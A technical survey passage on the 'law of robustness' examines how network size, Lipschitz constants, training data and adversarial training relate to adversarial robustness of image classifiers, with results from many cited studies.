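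In simulations with Gaussian inputs, d = 1,000 and n of 400, 800 and 1,600, the sensitivity of both the random features and tangent kernel models levelled off with tanh as the number of parameters grew, but kept falling with t². In the tangent kernel model, the tanh plateau was about ten times higher than the values for t². The same difference appeared on two classes each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Since random features with t² became more robust with size, the negative result for random features depends on the activation.

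### Infinitely wide networks and the average slope

In *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, Dohmatob (2021) studied the same two models using a different measure, the root mean square of the slope over uniformly random points on the sphere. Steep regions barely affect this measure if data almost never fall in them.

Since some interpolating functions are nearly flat on average, no lower bound on this measure holds for all functions. Dohmatob's bounds instead cover every function that is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training points. This includes the outcome of kernel regression, with or without a penalty on large weights. If the training error is below the noise level, the average slope is at least of order

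(σ² − training error) · √n,

up to logarithms. This holds for infinitely wide networks in both models when d is at least of order n, and for random features when m is proportional to d. For a tangent kernel model with m proportional to d, the bound has √(n/m) in place of √n.

The smallest-norm interpolating solution for ReLU attains the bound for infinite width. An infinitely wide ReLU network trained in the lazy regime is therefore no smoother on average than a plain linear model. Both have an average slope of order √n, which is about 28 with n = d = 784 and random-sign labels.

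### Stopping early or training to the end

All of these results concern models that fit the noise. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, compared such models with ones whose training stops early. As in Peng and Yang's result on interpolation, the labels are a smooth function f* plus noise, and an attacker may move each input x by up to r. The inputs lie in a cube of fixed dimension d.

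If f* has smoothness s, which roughly counts how many derivatives it has, no method can achieve a worst-case error below order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term is the error due to the attack, because f* itself changes between x and the altered input. The second is the usual error from learning from n noisy examples. For s above d/2, Hou and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide ReLU network in the tangent kernel regime reaches this rate if training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). The network needs no adversarial examples during training.

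If training continues until the network interpolates, the error is at least of order log(nrᵈ) whenever nrᵈ grows without limit. The quantity nrᵈ is proportional to the number of training points within the attacker's reach. The attacker again moves the input to the training point with the largest noise, which grows slowly but without limit as more points come within reach. The largest of 100 independent Gaussian errors is typically about 2.5σ, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9σ. The same lower bound applies to any training time beyond n^(1+6/d).

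It also applies to a kernel with an added narrow spike, which fits the noisy training data exactly but still becomes more accurate on unaltered inputs as n grows. So good accuracy on ordinary test data does not guarantee robustness.

In simulations with one and five input variables and on a medical dataset with ten, the error under attack first fell and then rose during training. The rise was drastic in one dimension, while in the other cases the error levelled off at a high value. Hou and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 100,000 neurons on ten points in one dimension. At the best stopping time the network followed f* smoothly, but by the end of training it had a sharp peak at each noisy point.

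The lower bound, like Peng and Yang's result, matters only in low dimensions, where training points lie within the attacker's reach. The theorems also assume infinite width, so they do not show how large a network has to be.

### How loose the estimates for real networks are

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a real network exactly is intractable. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) instead bounded it from below by the steepest slope at any training point and from above by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

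For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper estimate was around 10²⁷ even before training. If each of fifty layers stretches its input by at most 3.5, multiplying these limits gives a bound of about 10²⁷, even if no input is stretched that much by every layer at once. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the weight norms of all layers often grow well above one during the training of ResNet18 and a deep ReLU network, which makes the product larger.

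Khromov and Singh argue that the lower estimate is much closer to the truth. They tested this on three overlapping classes in the plane, where they could sample the whole input region densely. The steepest slope among a million sampled points was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and an upper estimate of 389. The function was steepest near the decision boundary, and the training points lay close to it.

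Dense sampling is impossible for images, so they searched near the data instead. For ResNet18, the slopes at a million mixtures of the 1,000 training images where the network was steepest were less than twice as large as those at ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, adversarially altered images raised the estimate only slightly. This is good evidence about slopes near real images, which matter most to an attacker. But the law's constant is the maximum slope over all inputs, and the search could have missed steep places elsewhere. Even the lower estimate, calculated once on all of ImageNet, takes almost as much computation as training the network.

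### The Lipschitz constant grows during training

Khromov and Singh trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional variant of MNIST. During training, the lower estimate grew 63-fold with 256 neurons per hidden layer and 40-fold with 65,536. Training therefore changes even a very wide network's function greatly from its random start, and the final slope depends little on the initial one.

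Part of this growth may come from the larger scores that cross-entropy training produces. But the estimates also grew when Khromov and Singh trained with squared error, whose targets are fixed, so larger scores don't fully explain the growth.

There is little theory on whether ordinary training makes large models smooth. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) analyses networks before training and leaves trained ones to future work. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes how the Lipschitz constant changes during training as an open problem that only a few studies have examined.

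### Width and the interpolation threshold

Past a certain size, wider networks become smoother without any special training. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. They used no weight decay, batch normalisation or other explicit regularisation. They measured the root mean square of the slope at the training points, which is smaller than the steepest slope. This average rose with width up to the interpolation threshold, the smallest width at which the network classifies every training example correctly, and then fell. The test error and the product of the layers' norms followed the same pattern. The slopes of vision transformers also peaked and then fell.

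Khromov and Singh found the same peak in the steepest slope when they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. They also found it with fully connected networks, vision transformers and smaller datasets.

The peak is compatible with the law, even though √(nd/p) only falls as p grows. Networks below the threshold leave much of the noise unfitted, so they can be both small and smooth. Once a network can fit all the data, the law sets a high minimum for its Lipschitz constant. That minimum falls as parameters are added, and the measured constants fall too. Von Berg and colleagues found that class stability also mostly improved with width.

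Khromov and Singh also varied the noise by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. At every noise level, the steepest slope rose and then fell as width increased, and the peak moved to larger networks as the noise increased. For a network of fixed size, more noise made the function first steeper and then smoother, since a network that cannot memorise random labels does best by predicting a constant. Heavily overparameterised networks fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones.

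Of these measurements, this one comes closest to the law's setting, but it does not confirm the rate √(nd/p). The law only sets a minimum, and a trained network may stay far above it, as Shmalo's did. The peak also appeared with unshuffled labels, which have little noise, so label noise may not be its only cause.

Gamba and colleagues propose a mechanism for the fall. The gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's weights and the gradient with respect to the input both contain the same signal, which backpropagation sends back to the first layer. If this signal is u, the input is x and the first layer's weight matrix is W₁, then the weight gradient has length ‖u‖ · ‖x‖ and the input gradient has length at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖u‖. So

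‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖.

A network whose output reacts little to changes in its weights therefore also reacts little to changes in its input, as long as W₁ is not too large. Gamba and colleagues found that the curvature of the training loss around the final weights also peaked near the threshold and fell beyond it. They attribute this to wide networks ending training in flatter regions of the loss, where the function is smoother around the training data. The inequality limits slopes only at the training points, so the function could still be steep elsewhere.

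### Depth and initialisation

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, examined how the starting weights affect robustness in deep ReLU networks. Their measure is the average change in the output, to first order, when a random perturbation moves the input. For the common He initialisation, with D layers, m neurons per layer and K outputs, they bound this change per unit of perturbation by a constant times

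√(D³m/d) · e^(−m/D³) + √(K/d).

As m grows, the first term rises until m is about D³/2 and then falls toward zero, so the bound approaches a constant for wide networks. Earlier analyses of lazy training gave bounds that grow like √m, which suggested that width harms robustness. The position of the peak in this bound depends on depth and not on the number of training examples, so the interpolation threshold does not cause it.

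Depth makes the bound worse under He initialisation. Under LeCun initialisation, which starts with smaller weights, each additional layer multiplies the bound by about 0.71, so the bound for ten layers is about one-sixteenth of the bound for two. But this initialisation shrinks the signal in every layer, as Zhu and colleagues note, which makes deep networks hard to train. A network with smaller outputs is more stable by this measure even if its decisions are just as easy to change.

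Their experiments on MNIST, with 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer and 2 to 10 layers, matched these predictions. Two-layer networks that started from very small weights, which training then changed substantially, were more stable than lazily trained ones and became steadily more stable as width increased.

Bombari and colleagues point out that this measure reflects average rather than adversarial robustness. Because random perturbations change a function's output far less than deliberate ones, a network can be stable by this measure and still have a Lipschitz constant of order √d.

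## How much model size adversarial training needs

Ordinary training often finds smoother functions as networks grow past the interpolation threshold, but those functions remain easy to attack. Adversarial training targets this weakness directly, and in most experiments that vary model size, larger adversarially trained networks are more robust. The size of the gain depends on the training data and method. These experiments limit how much an attack can change each pixel, and they measure accuracy on attacked test images, not Lipschitz constants.

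### A threshold on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and repeatedly doubled its width. The smallest version has two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 neurons. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the networks range from about 13,000 parameters to about 3 million. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD changes the image in many small steps that raise the loss, and moves it back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

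Bubeck and Sellke read the results off the published plot. Robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at around 3 million. Each step in the series quadruples the parameter count, so the plot shows where the jump happens only to within a factor of about four.

When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every image, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. This happened even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate on unaltered digits.

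The 95% figure depends on the strength of the attack. In a separate test, a network of the largest size was 93.2% accurate against a 40-step attack, but only 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random starting points. Size alone did not protect the network, since after ordinary training the same architecture classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly but only 6.4% under a one-step attack.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, a residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections) ten times wider than the standard version reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues expected even larger networks to do better.

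### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested that expectation on ImageNet by adding layers. They allowed changes of up to 16/255 and ran the test attack for 2,000 steps.

| Layers | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
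| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers improved accuracy by only 0.5 points under ordinary training, but added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, whereas ordinary accuracy had levelled off at around 200.

The attack tried to push each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class. These figures overstate robustness against an attacker who accepts any wrong class, because that task is easier. The comparison between depths is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

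Other changes to the training procedure mattered more than depth. Xie and Yuille trained the 152-layer network on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images, which gave 20.9% robust accuracy. Removing the unaltered images raised it to 39.2%. They traced the difference to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over a group of images. Unaltered and attacked images have different averages, so mixing them distorts the rescaling. Using fixed averages for the last ten passes through the data added another 3 points. Together, the two changes added about 21 points, compared with 4.5 from the extra 486 layers.

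### Width, depth and extra data on CIFAR-10

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied depth and width together in WideResNets, which are residual networks described by a number of layers and a width factor. The parameter count grows roughly in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width factor. They trained each size once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from a larger collection, labeled by a separate classifier. The table gives robust accuracy for changes of up to 8/255.

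| Layers | Width factor | Parameters | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10 | 36 million | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 28 | 20 | 146 million | 51.8% | 59.9% |
| 46 | 15 | 147 million | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| 34 | 20 | 186 million | 52.9% | 60.9% |
| 46 | 20 | 262 million | 53.2% | 61.1% |

Increasing the number of parameters sevenfold added 2 to 3 points. Ten runs of the smallest network differed by about a quarter of a point, so the overall trend is real, but some individual steps can't be distinguished from noise. For example, widening the 28-layer network from a width factor of 15 to 20 changed nothing on CIFAR-10 alone.

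Robustness also depends on more than the number of parameters. The second and third networks in the table are almost the same size, but the deeper one is about a point more robust when both are trained without extra images.

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points for the smallest network and 7.9 for the largest, about three times as much as the additional parameters did. With a newly selected set, 200,000 images gave 57.3% robust accuracy, 500,000 gave 59.1% and a million gave 58.9%. Gowal and colleagues had ranked the images by how well they matched the CIFAR-10 classes, so the larger sets included less relevant ones.

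Their best recipe averages the network's weights over training, uses a smoother activation function, and trains with TRADES, a loss that adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. With extra data, this recipe reached 62.8% with 36 million parameters and 65.9% with 267 million. The recipe added about 4.4 points to the smaller network's score, and the larger size added about 3 more.

### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

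Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that width can worsen one part of robustness, perturbation stability. This is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct.

The networks are 34-layer WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which penalizes changed predictions with weight λ. Earlier work had tuned λ on small networks and then used the same value, 6, on large ones. The first results below use λ = 6 for every width, and the last two columns use the best of six λ values for each width. The attack is 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255.

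| Width factor | Parameters | Stable at λ = 6 | Robust at λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 million | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 46 million | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, wider networks were more accurate on unaltered images but less stable. The two effects roughly cancelled between width factors 5 and 10, so the larger network appeared to gain no robustness. With λ tuned for each width, it gained 0.8 points. A comparison at fixed settings can therefore hide the benefit of width, and the experiment does not show that width harms robustness. Even after tuning, the benefit shrinks quickly. The first 25-fold increase in parameters added 7.6 points, whereas the next fourfold increase added 0.8.

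Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to steeper slopes. The steepest slope of the loss that they found near training images grew with width during adversarial training. They also proved that, for very wide networks in the lazy regime, this slope is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the number of layers. This upper bound does not show that the slope actually grows with width, and the later bound by Zhu and colleagues levels off for wide networks. The measurements are stronger evidence, although they come from networks trained with a fixed λ, which the paper advises against.

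### Small returns from compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how far computing power alone could raise robust accuracy. They trained 320 WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters on CIFAR-10, varying the loss, activation function, number of attack steps, training length and use of a million synthetic images. They fitted a power law to the best model at each level of compute and found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack grows like compute to the power 0.01.

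With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, for example raising it from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much compute, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the exponent has one significant digit. The exponent also doesn't measure the effect of model size alone, since compute includes longer training and stronger attacks.

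Of the choices examined, synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters mattered most. Without synthetic images, results depended strongly on the loss function and on whether training used weight averaging. Adding synthetic images made those two choices matter less and model size matter more.

They also tried to reproduce a published result of 63.58% for a network with about 266 million parameters, but reached only 59.92% despite repeatedly checking the code and settings. That gap is larger than the 3 points that Gowal and colleagues gained by making their network seven times larger. Comparing networks of slightly different sizes across papers is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

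The evidence for language models is less settled. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that larger models resist some attacks better but that scaling makes other problems worse. It also warns that experiments with a fixed attack budget and a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because stronger attacks can change how the models rank.

### A formula for size, data and image quality

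Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects that the other experiments combine. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, showing each network each image about once. To vary image quality, they used seven versions of the image generators. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The FIDs ranged from 35.5 to 1.65.

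They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, with one term for the number of parameters p, one for the number of training images n, and a constant. For the best images, with an FID of 1.65, the fitted formula is

loss ≈ 6.69/p^0.24 + 7.5/n^0.23 + 0.56.

Both exponents are small, so doubling the network reduces the first term by only 15%. The constant remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited data. It depends on image quality and falls to 0.48 for perfect images. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy, which drops by about 0.75 percentage points for every 0.01 increase in loss.

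Their best model has 366 million parameters. After training on 500 million images, counting repeats, it reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images.

| Change to the best model | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7% |
| Twice as many parameters | 74.3% |
| Unlimited parameters | 78.1% |
| Unlimited images of the same quality | 79.3% |
| Unlimited parameters and images | 83.7% |
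| Unlimited parameters and perfect, unlimited images | 89.8% |

The formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which tends to be about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack, so it matches the measured 73.71% slightly less closely than it appears to. By this estimate, unlimited model size would add 4.4 points, less than unlimited data would.

The formula also implies that the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate to make the best use of the available compute. By this standard, the previous record model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute. It reached 70.69%, while a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images with the same compute reached 71.59%. Near the best allocation, a network half the size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

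Size and data can therefore replace each other to some extent. Taken literally, the formula would allow a network with about 12 million parameters to match the 366-million-parameter model if it had unlimited images. But Bartoldson and colleagues' main fit excludes most of the runs that could test this, those with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images, because small networks underfit large datasets. Their smallest network, with 6 million parameters, had a higher loss than the formula predicted when trained on many images. This is evidence that a small network reaches a limit that extra data can't remove, at least with this training method.

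### The ceiling near 90%

With perfect images and unlimited compute, the formula levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. To look for an explanation, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that fooled their best model under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these images. If people also recognise every image that the model classified correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46%.

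The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Some were ambiguous. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong prediction as the model. One attacked photograph of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy was 79.49%, and people's was an estimated 96.46%.

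If an attack changes what an image shows but the label stays the same, the label becomes wrong. No amount of scale lets a model predict such wrong labels on new images, which plausibly explains a ceiling below 100%. The close match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence, because the human study had three participants, all from the research team, and they saw images designed to fool the model rather than people.

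The ceiling also depends on the form of the fitted formula. A second formula, in which poor images can limit the benefit of more data, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. A plain power law has no constant, so it has no ceiling. At 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the compute of the best model, the plain power law predicts a loss of 0.50 (88% accuracy) on one of the better sets of images, whereas the two formulas with a constant predict 0.61 (80%) and 0.63 (79%). No experiment has come near that scale, so the data do not directly show which is right.

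In every version, progress from scale alone is slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of their reference processors. The best CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's VanillaBench, from 2026, is 75.28%, less than two points higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model. By their formula, a gain of that size takes about twice the parameters and twice the images, or four times the compute.

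### Theory in which extra parameters do harm

Some simplified models become less robust as they grow. The simplest example is linear regression with irrelevant inputs. An attacker who can move the input by a distance r can change w·x by r‖w‖, so the worst squared error at a point with label y is

(|y − w·x| + r‖w‖)².

Every parameter that fits some noise makes w longer. In the earlier linear example with 60,000 examples and 784 inputs, fitting the noise raised the length of w from 1 to about 1.9. Adding 2,352 more coordinates of the same variance, unrelated to the label, raises the length to about 3.4. For r = 0.1, the attacker's effect on the output grows from 0.19 to 0.34. On unaltered inputs, the extra coordinates increase the expected squared error by only 0.01. Adversarial training limits this effect by penalising long weight vectors, but the penalty also shrinks the useful part of w.

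Wu, Chen and colleagues report that Raghunathan and others (2020) traced the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in linear regression to overparameterisation and too little data. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) extends the analysis to random features models. It derives an exact formula for the robust test error after adversarial training, in the limit where the numbers of examples, dimensions and parameters grow in proportion. According to this formula, high overparameterisation can increase this error.

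This result does not contradict the law of robustness, which is only a lower bound on size. It also has limited relevance to the experiments with deep networks, because extra neurons in a random features model add more random features, while a deep network can learn features that suit the task. Bombari and colleagues found a related weakness in ordinary training, where random features models with common activations stayed steep at every size.

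### Fitting, optimisation and generalisation

A larger network could improve robust accuracy in three ways. It may be able to represent a function that fits the attacked training images, training may find such a function more easily, or the function it finds may work better on new images. Test accuracy alone cannot separate these effects. Xie and Yuille, for example, argue that deeper networks are more robust on ImageNet because shallower ones underfit, but their evidence is test accuracy, which would also rise if deeper networks only generalised better.

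The loss on attacked training images is a more direct measure of fit. Mądry and colleagues found that this loss fell as their networks grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and Zhang write that about a million parameters are enough to fit CIFAR-10 robustly, and 10 to 100 million to fit ImageNet. They present these figures as empirical observations but describe no experiment behind them. If the figures are right, most networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments had far more parameters than they needed to fit the training set robustly, so the ability to fit that set cannot explain why a network with 262 million parameters did better than one with 36 million.

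Experiments that add data to a network of fixed size suggest that the limit is generalisation rather than size. Extra images raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' 36-million-parameter network from 50.8% to 58.4%, so its size had not limited it to 50.8%. The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described is further evidence that poor generalisation often limits networks trained on 50,000 images.

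In the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, however, data was so abundant that a network saw almost every image only once and had no later chance to benefit from memorising it. The advantage of a larger network must therefore come mainly from what it can represent or how well it trains. This fits the observation by Debenedetti and colleagues that model size matters more once synthetic images are available.

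The small MNIST networks that gave the same answer to every image may have been unable to represent a robust classifier, as Mądry and colleagues suggest, or training may have become stuck at a constant answer even though better weights existed. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, so the jump at 200,000 parameters shows where this training method starts to work but does not establish the smallest network that could be robust.

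Later results on CIFAR-10 show that such thresholds can change substantially. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% robust accuracy with a wide network of about 46 million parameters. Using a modified version of the same training method, Wu, Chen and colleagues reached 49.2% against a similar 20-step attack with a network of about 0.5 million parameters. The small network classified only 74% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87% for the large one, so it was not better overall.

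Distillation could provide a sharper test. If a small network failed to reach high robust accuracy through direct adversarial training but then reached it by copying a large robust network, the obstacle would have been optimisation. A failure to copy would be harder to interpret, because the copying procedure might be at fault.

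## Whether scale is a necessary condition for robustness

Larger networks are usually more robust after adversarial training. Bubeck and Sellke regard their law as an explanation and write that "scale is actually necessary to achieve robustness". This claim goes further than their theorem, which concerns smooth functions that fit noisy labels. Applying the theorem to image classifiers requires several assumptions about the models and the data.

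### The argument in steps

The inference has four premises:

1. A robust model fits its training data below the noise level.
2. A robust model has a Lipschitz constant L of order 1, on the scale where inputs have length about 1.
3. Real data concentrate like an isoperimetric distribution with some effective dimension d.
4. The number of parameters measures how many different functions a model can represent.

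If all four hold, a robust model trained on n examples needs at least about nd parameters. Solving the law for p gives a more detailed version,

p ≥ (ε/σ)² · nd / L²,

up to constants and logarithms. A premise that is only partly true can therefore change the forecast a great deal. If L may be 10 instead of 1, for example, the required number of parameters falls by a factor of 100.

### Premise 1: robust models fit the noise

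A model can be robust without matching any label noise. If it outputs the average label for each input, the law gives no lower bound on its size. The number of parameters it needs depends on how complicated the average label is as a function of the input. Matching the noise doesn't help on new inputs, and for smooth models it creates the gap between robust training error and robust test error that More and colleagues derived.

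The best defence of the premise is Bubeck and Sellke's looser interpretation of the noise level as the error that good models make on new data. Under this interpretation, a network that classifies nearly every training image correctly, including the hard ones, fits below the noise level even if every label is right. This defence works only if the training error is well below the error on new images, which is common with 50,000 training images but can stop being true with much larger datasets.

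Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, trained a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% robust accuracy. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, its training set included 300 million synthetic images. The network has about 1.2 parameters per synthetic image and was trained on each one less than twice on average, so it had little opportunity to memorise them. With d = 3,072, nd is about 2,500 times the network's number of parameters.

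### Premise 2: robust models have a small Lipschitz constant

A classifier's decisions can be stable even if its score is very steep somewhere between the classes. Transformers strengthen this objection. Von Berg and colleagues point out that self-attention, a transformer's core operation, is in general not Lipschitz, yet some of the most robust ImageNet classifiers are transformers.

Using a steep score doesn't reduce the number of parameters needed for robustness, at least when weights have a fixed number of bits, because the signed distance to the decision boundary is a smooth score that gives the same decisions. The class-stability theorem of von Berg and colleagues makes no assumption about the score and also gives a requirement of order nd parameters.

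A harder objection is that common benchmarks test robustness only within a small radius r, which corresponds to a large Lipschitz constant L, about 1/r. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is about 0.23, so a typical image is about 88 away from the average image. Benchmarks for Euclidean distance often allow changes of length 2. On the law's scale, where the typical distance is about 1, this corresponds to L ≈ 44, and the required number of parameters falls from nd to about nd/1,900. Fitting n noisy labels takes order n parameters anyway, so at this radius the law adds a requirement only if d is above roughly 1,900.

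The more common limit allows each colour value to change by 4/255. The longest such change has length 6.1, which corresponds to L ≈ 14 and reduces nd by a factor of about 200. On MNIST, the usual limit of 0.3 per pixel allows changes of length 8.4, about the distance between a typical digit and the average one. An L of order 1 is therefore a more natural requirement for MNIST than for ImageNet. These conversions are rough because the theorem uses Euclidean distance. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a variant holds for per-pixel limits, but they did not prove one.

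One could answer that the benchmarks test too weak a form of robustness. People recognise objects despite changes with a norm far greater than 2, and a model that stable would need a much smaller L. The forecast of nd parameters is about this stronger robustness.

### Premise 3: real data concentrate

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry, and without it the best general bound loses the factor d. The usual way to apply the theorem to real data is to treat each class as a cluster that satisfies isoperimetry separately. For 1,000 clusters, the journal version of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem then requires about 136 million examples to hold with 99% probability, even if the labels are random and the model fits them exactly. The ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 classes but only 1.28 million training images. The larger ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images in 19,000 classes, for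 which the theorem would require about 3.1 billion images.

The reply is that these numbers come from loose constants in the proof. Even if the images fail the condition, small, smooth models may not be able to fit the noise. They could do so only if the images were scattered somewhat like the isolated points in the counterexample.

Image generators also give some reason to expect concentration. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers and a class label into a picture resembling those in ImageNet. The 128 numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, so BigGAN's pictures of any one class satisfy isoperimetry. Their effective dimension is at least 128/M², where M is the generator's Lipschitz constant, measured on the law's scale. M is unknown, so this bound doesn't settle how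 large the dimension is, and real photographs vary more than generated ones.

### Premise 4: parameters measure capacity

A single parameter with enough digits can encode a smooth fit to any dataset, so the law really sets a minimum number of bits. Its premise that weights have limited precision is the safest of the four, because it holds for real networks. With 16 bits per weight, the number of parameters required falls only from nd to about nd/11. Depth doesn't reduce it further, because the number of bits doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged in layers. If training uses only about 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues measured in transformers, the requirement falls only to about nd/2.5.

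### The forecast for MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the robust MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. For 60,000 images and d between 15 and 150, Bubeck and Sellke's nd is between 0.9 and 9 million, which they round to 10⁶–10⁷. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at roughly 200,000 parameters and then rose slowly up to 3 million. They conclude that the law is far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which they estimate would require about 10⁴ parameters.

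The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the jump at 200,000 parameters lies about midway between the two predictions on a log scale. 200,000 is 3.3 times the 60,000 parameters needed for one per image, and the smallest value of nd is 4.5 times 200,000. The exact position of the jump is also uncertain. Only the slower improvement up to 3 million parameters falls inside the law's range.

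The calculation also leaves out the noise, which Bubeck and Sellke put at a couple of percent of error. If 2% of labels in a two-class problem are wrong, σ² is about 0.08, and smooth interpolation requires about σ²nd parameters, or between 70,000 and 700,000. The jump falls within this range, but the forecast can vary by a factor of ten, so its agreement with the experiment gives little support to the law.

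### The forecast for ImageNet

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke took n as 14 million and assumed an effective dimension in the thousands. With d = 2,000, nd is 28 billion, which falls within their published estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke therefore raised the "tantalizing possibility" that good robust models for ImageNet did not exist because networks were still too small.

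However, the same paper cites an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which lowers nd to 560 million, about fifty times less. The paper's MNIST range of 15 to 150 is about 1.5 to 15 times the estimate it cites for that dataset. Scaling the ImageNet estimate by the same factors would give a d of 60 to 600 and an nd of about 0.8 to 8 billion.

The choice of n, the number of training images, matters as much as the choice of d. The standard robustness benchmark uses only the 1.28 million images in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, but developers can train on far larger collections. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used up to 1.3 billion web images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

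| Training images n | nd for d = 40 | nd for d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 51 million | 2.6 billion |
| 14 million | 560 million | 28 billion |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 2.6 trillion |

The next table shows several robust ImageNet classifiers. The first four figures for accuracy under attack come from Reznik and colleagues and the last from Wang and colleagues. All use AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, but on different samples of test images.

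| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% |

If ImageNet's effective dimension d is about 40, the largest of these networks already has more than nd parameters for all 14 million images, and all but the ResNet do for the benchmark's 1.28 million, so size would not be the obstacle. If d is 2,000, the largest network would need about 28 times as many parameters to reach nd for the 14 million images.

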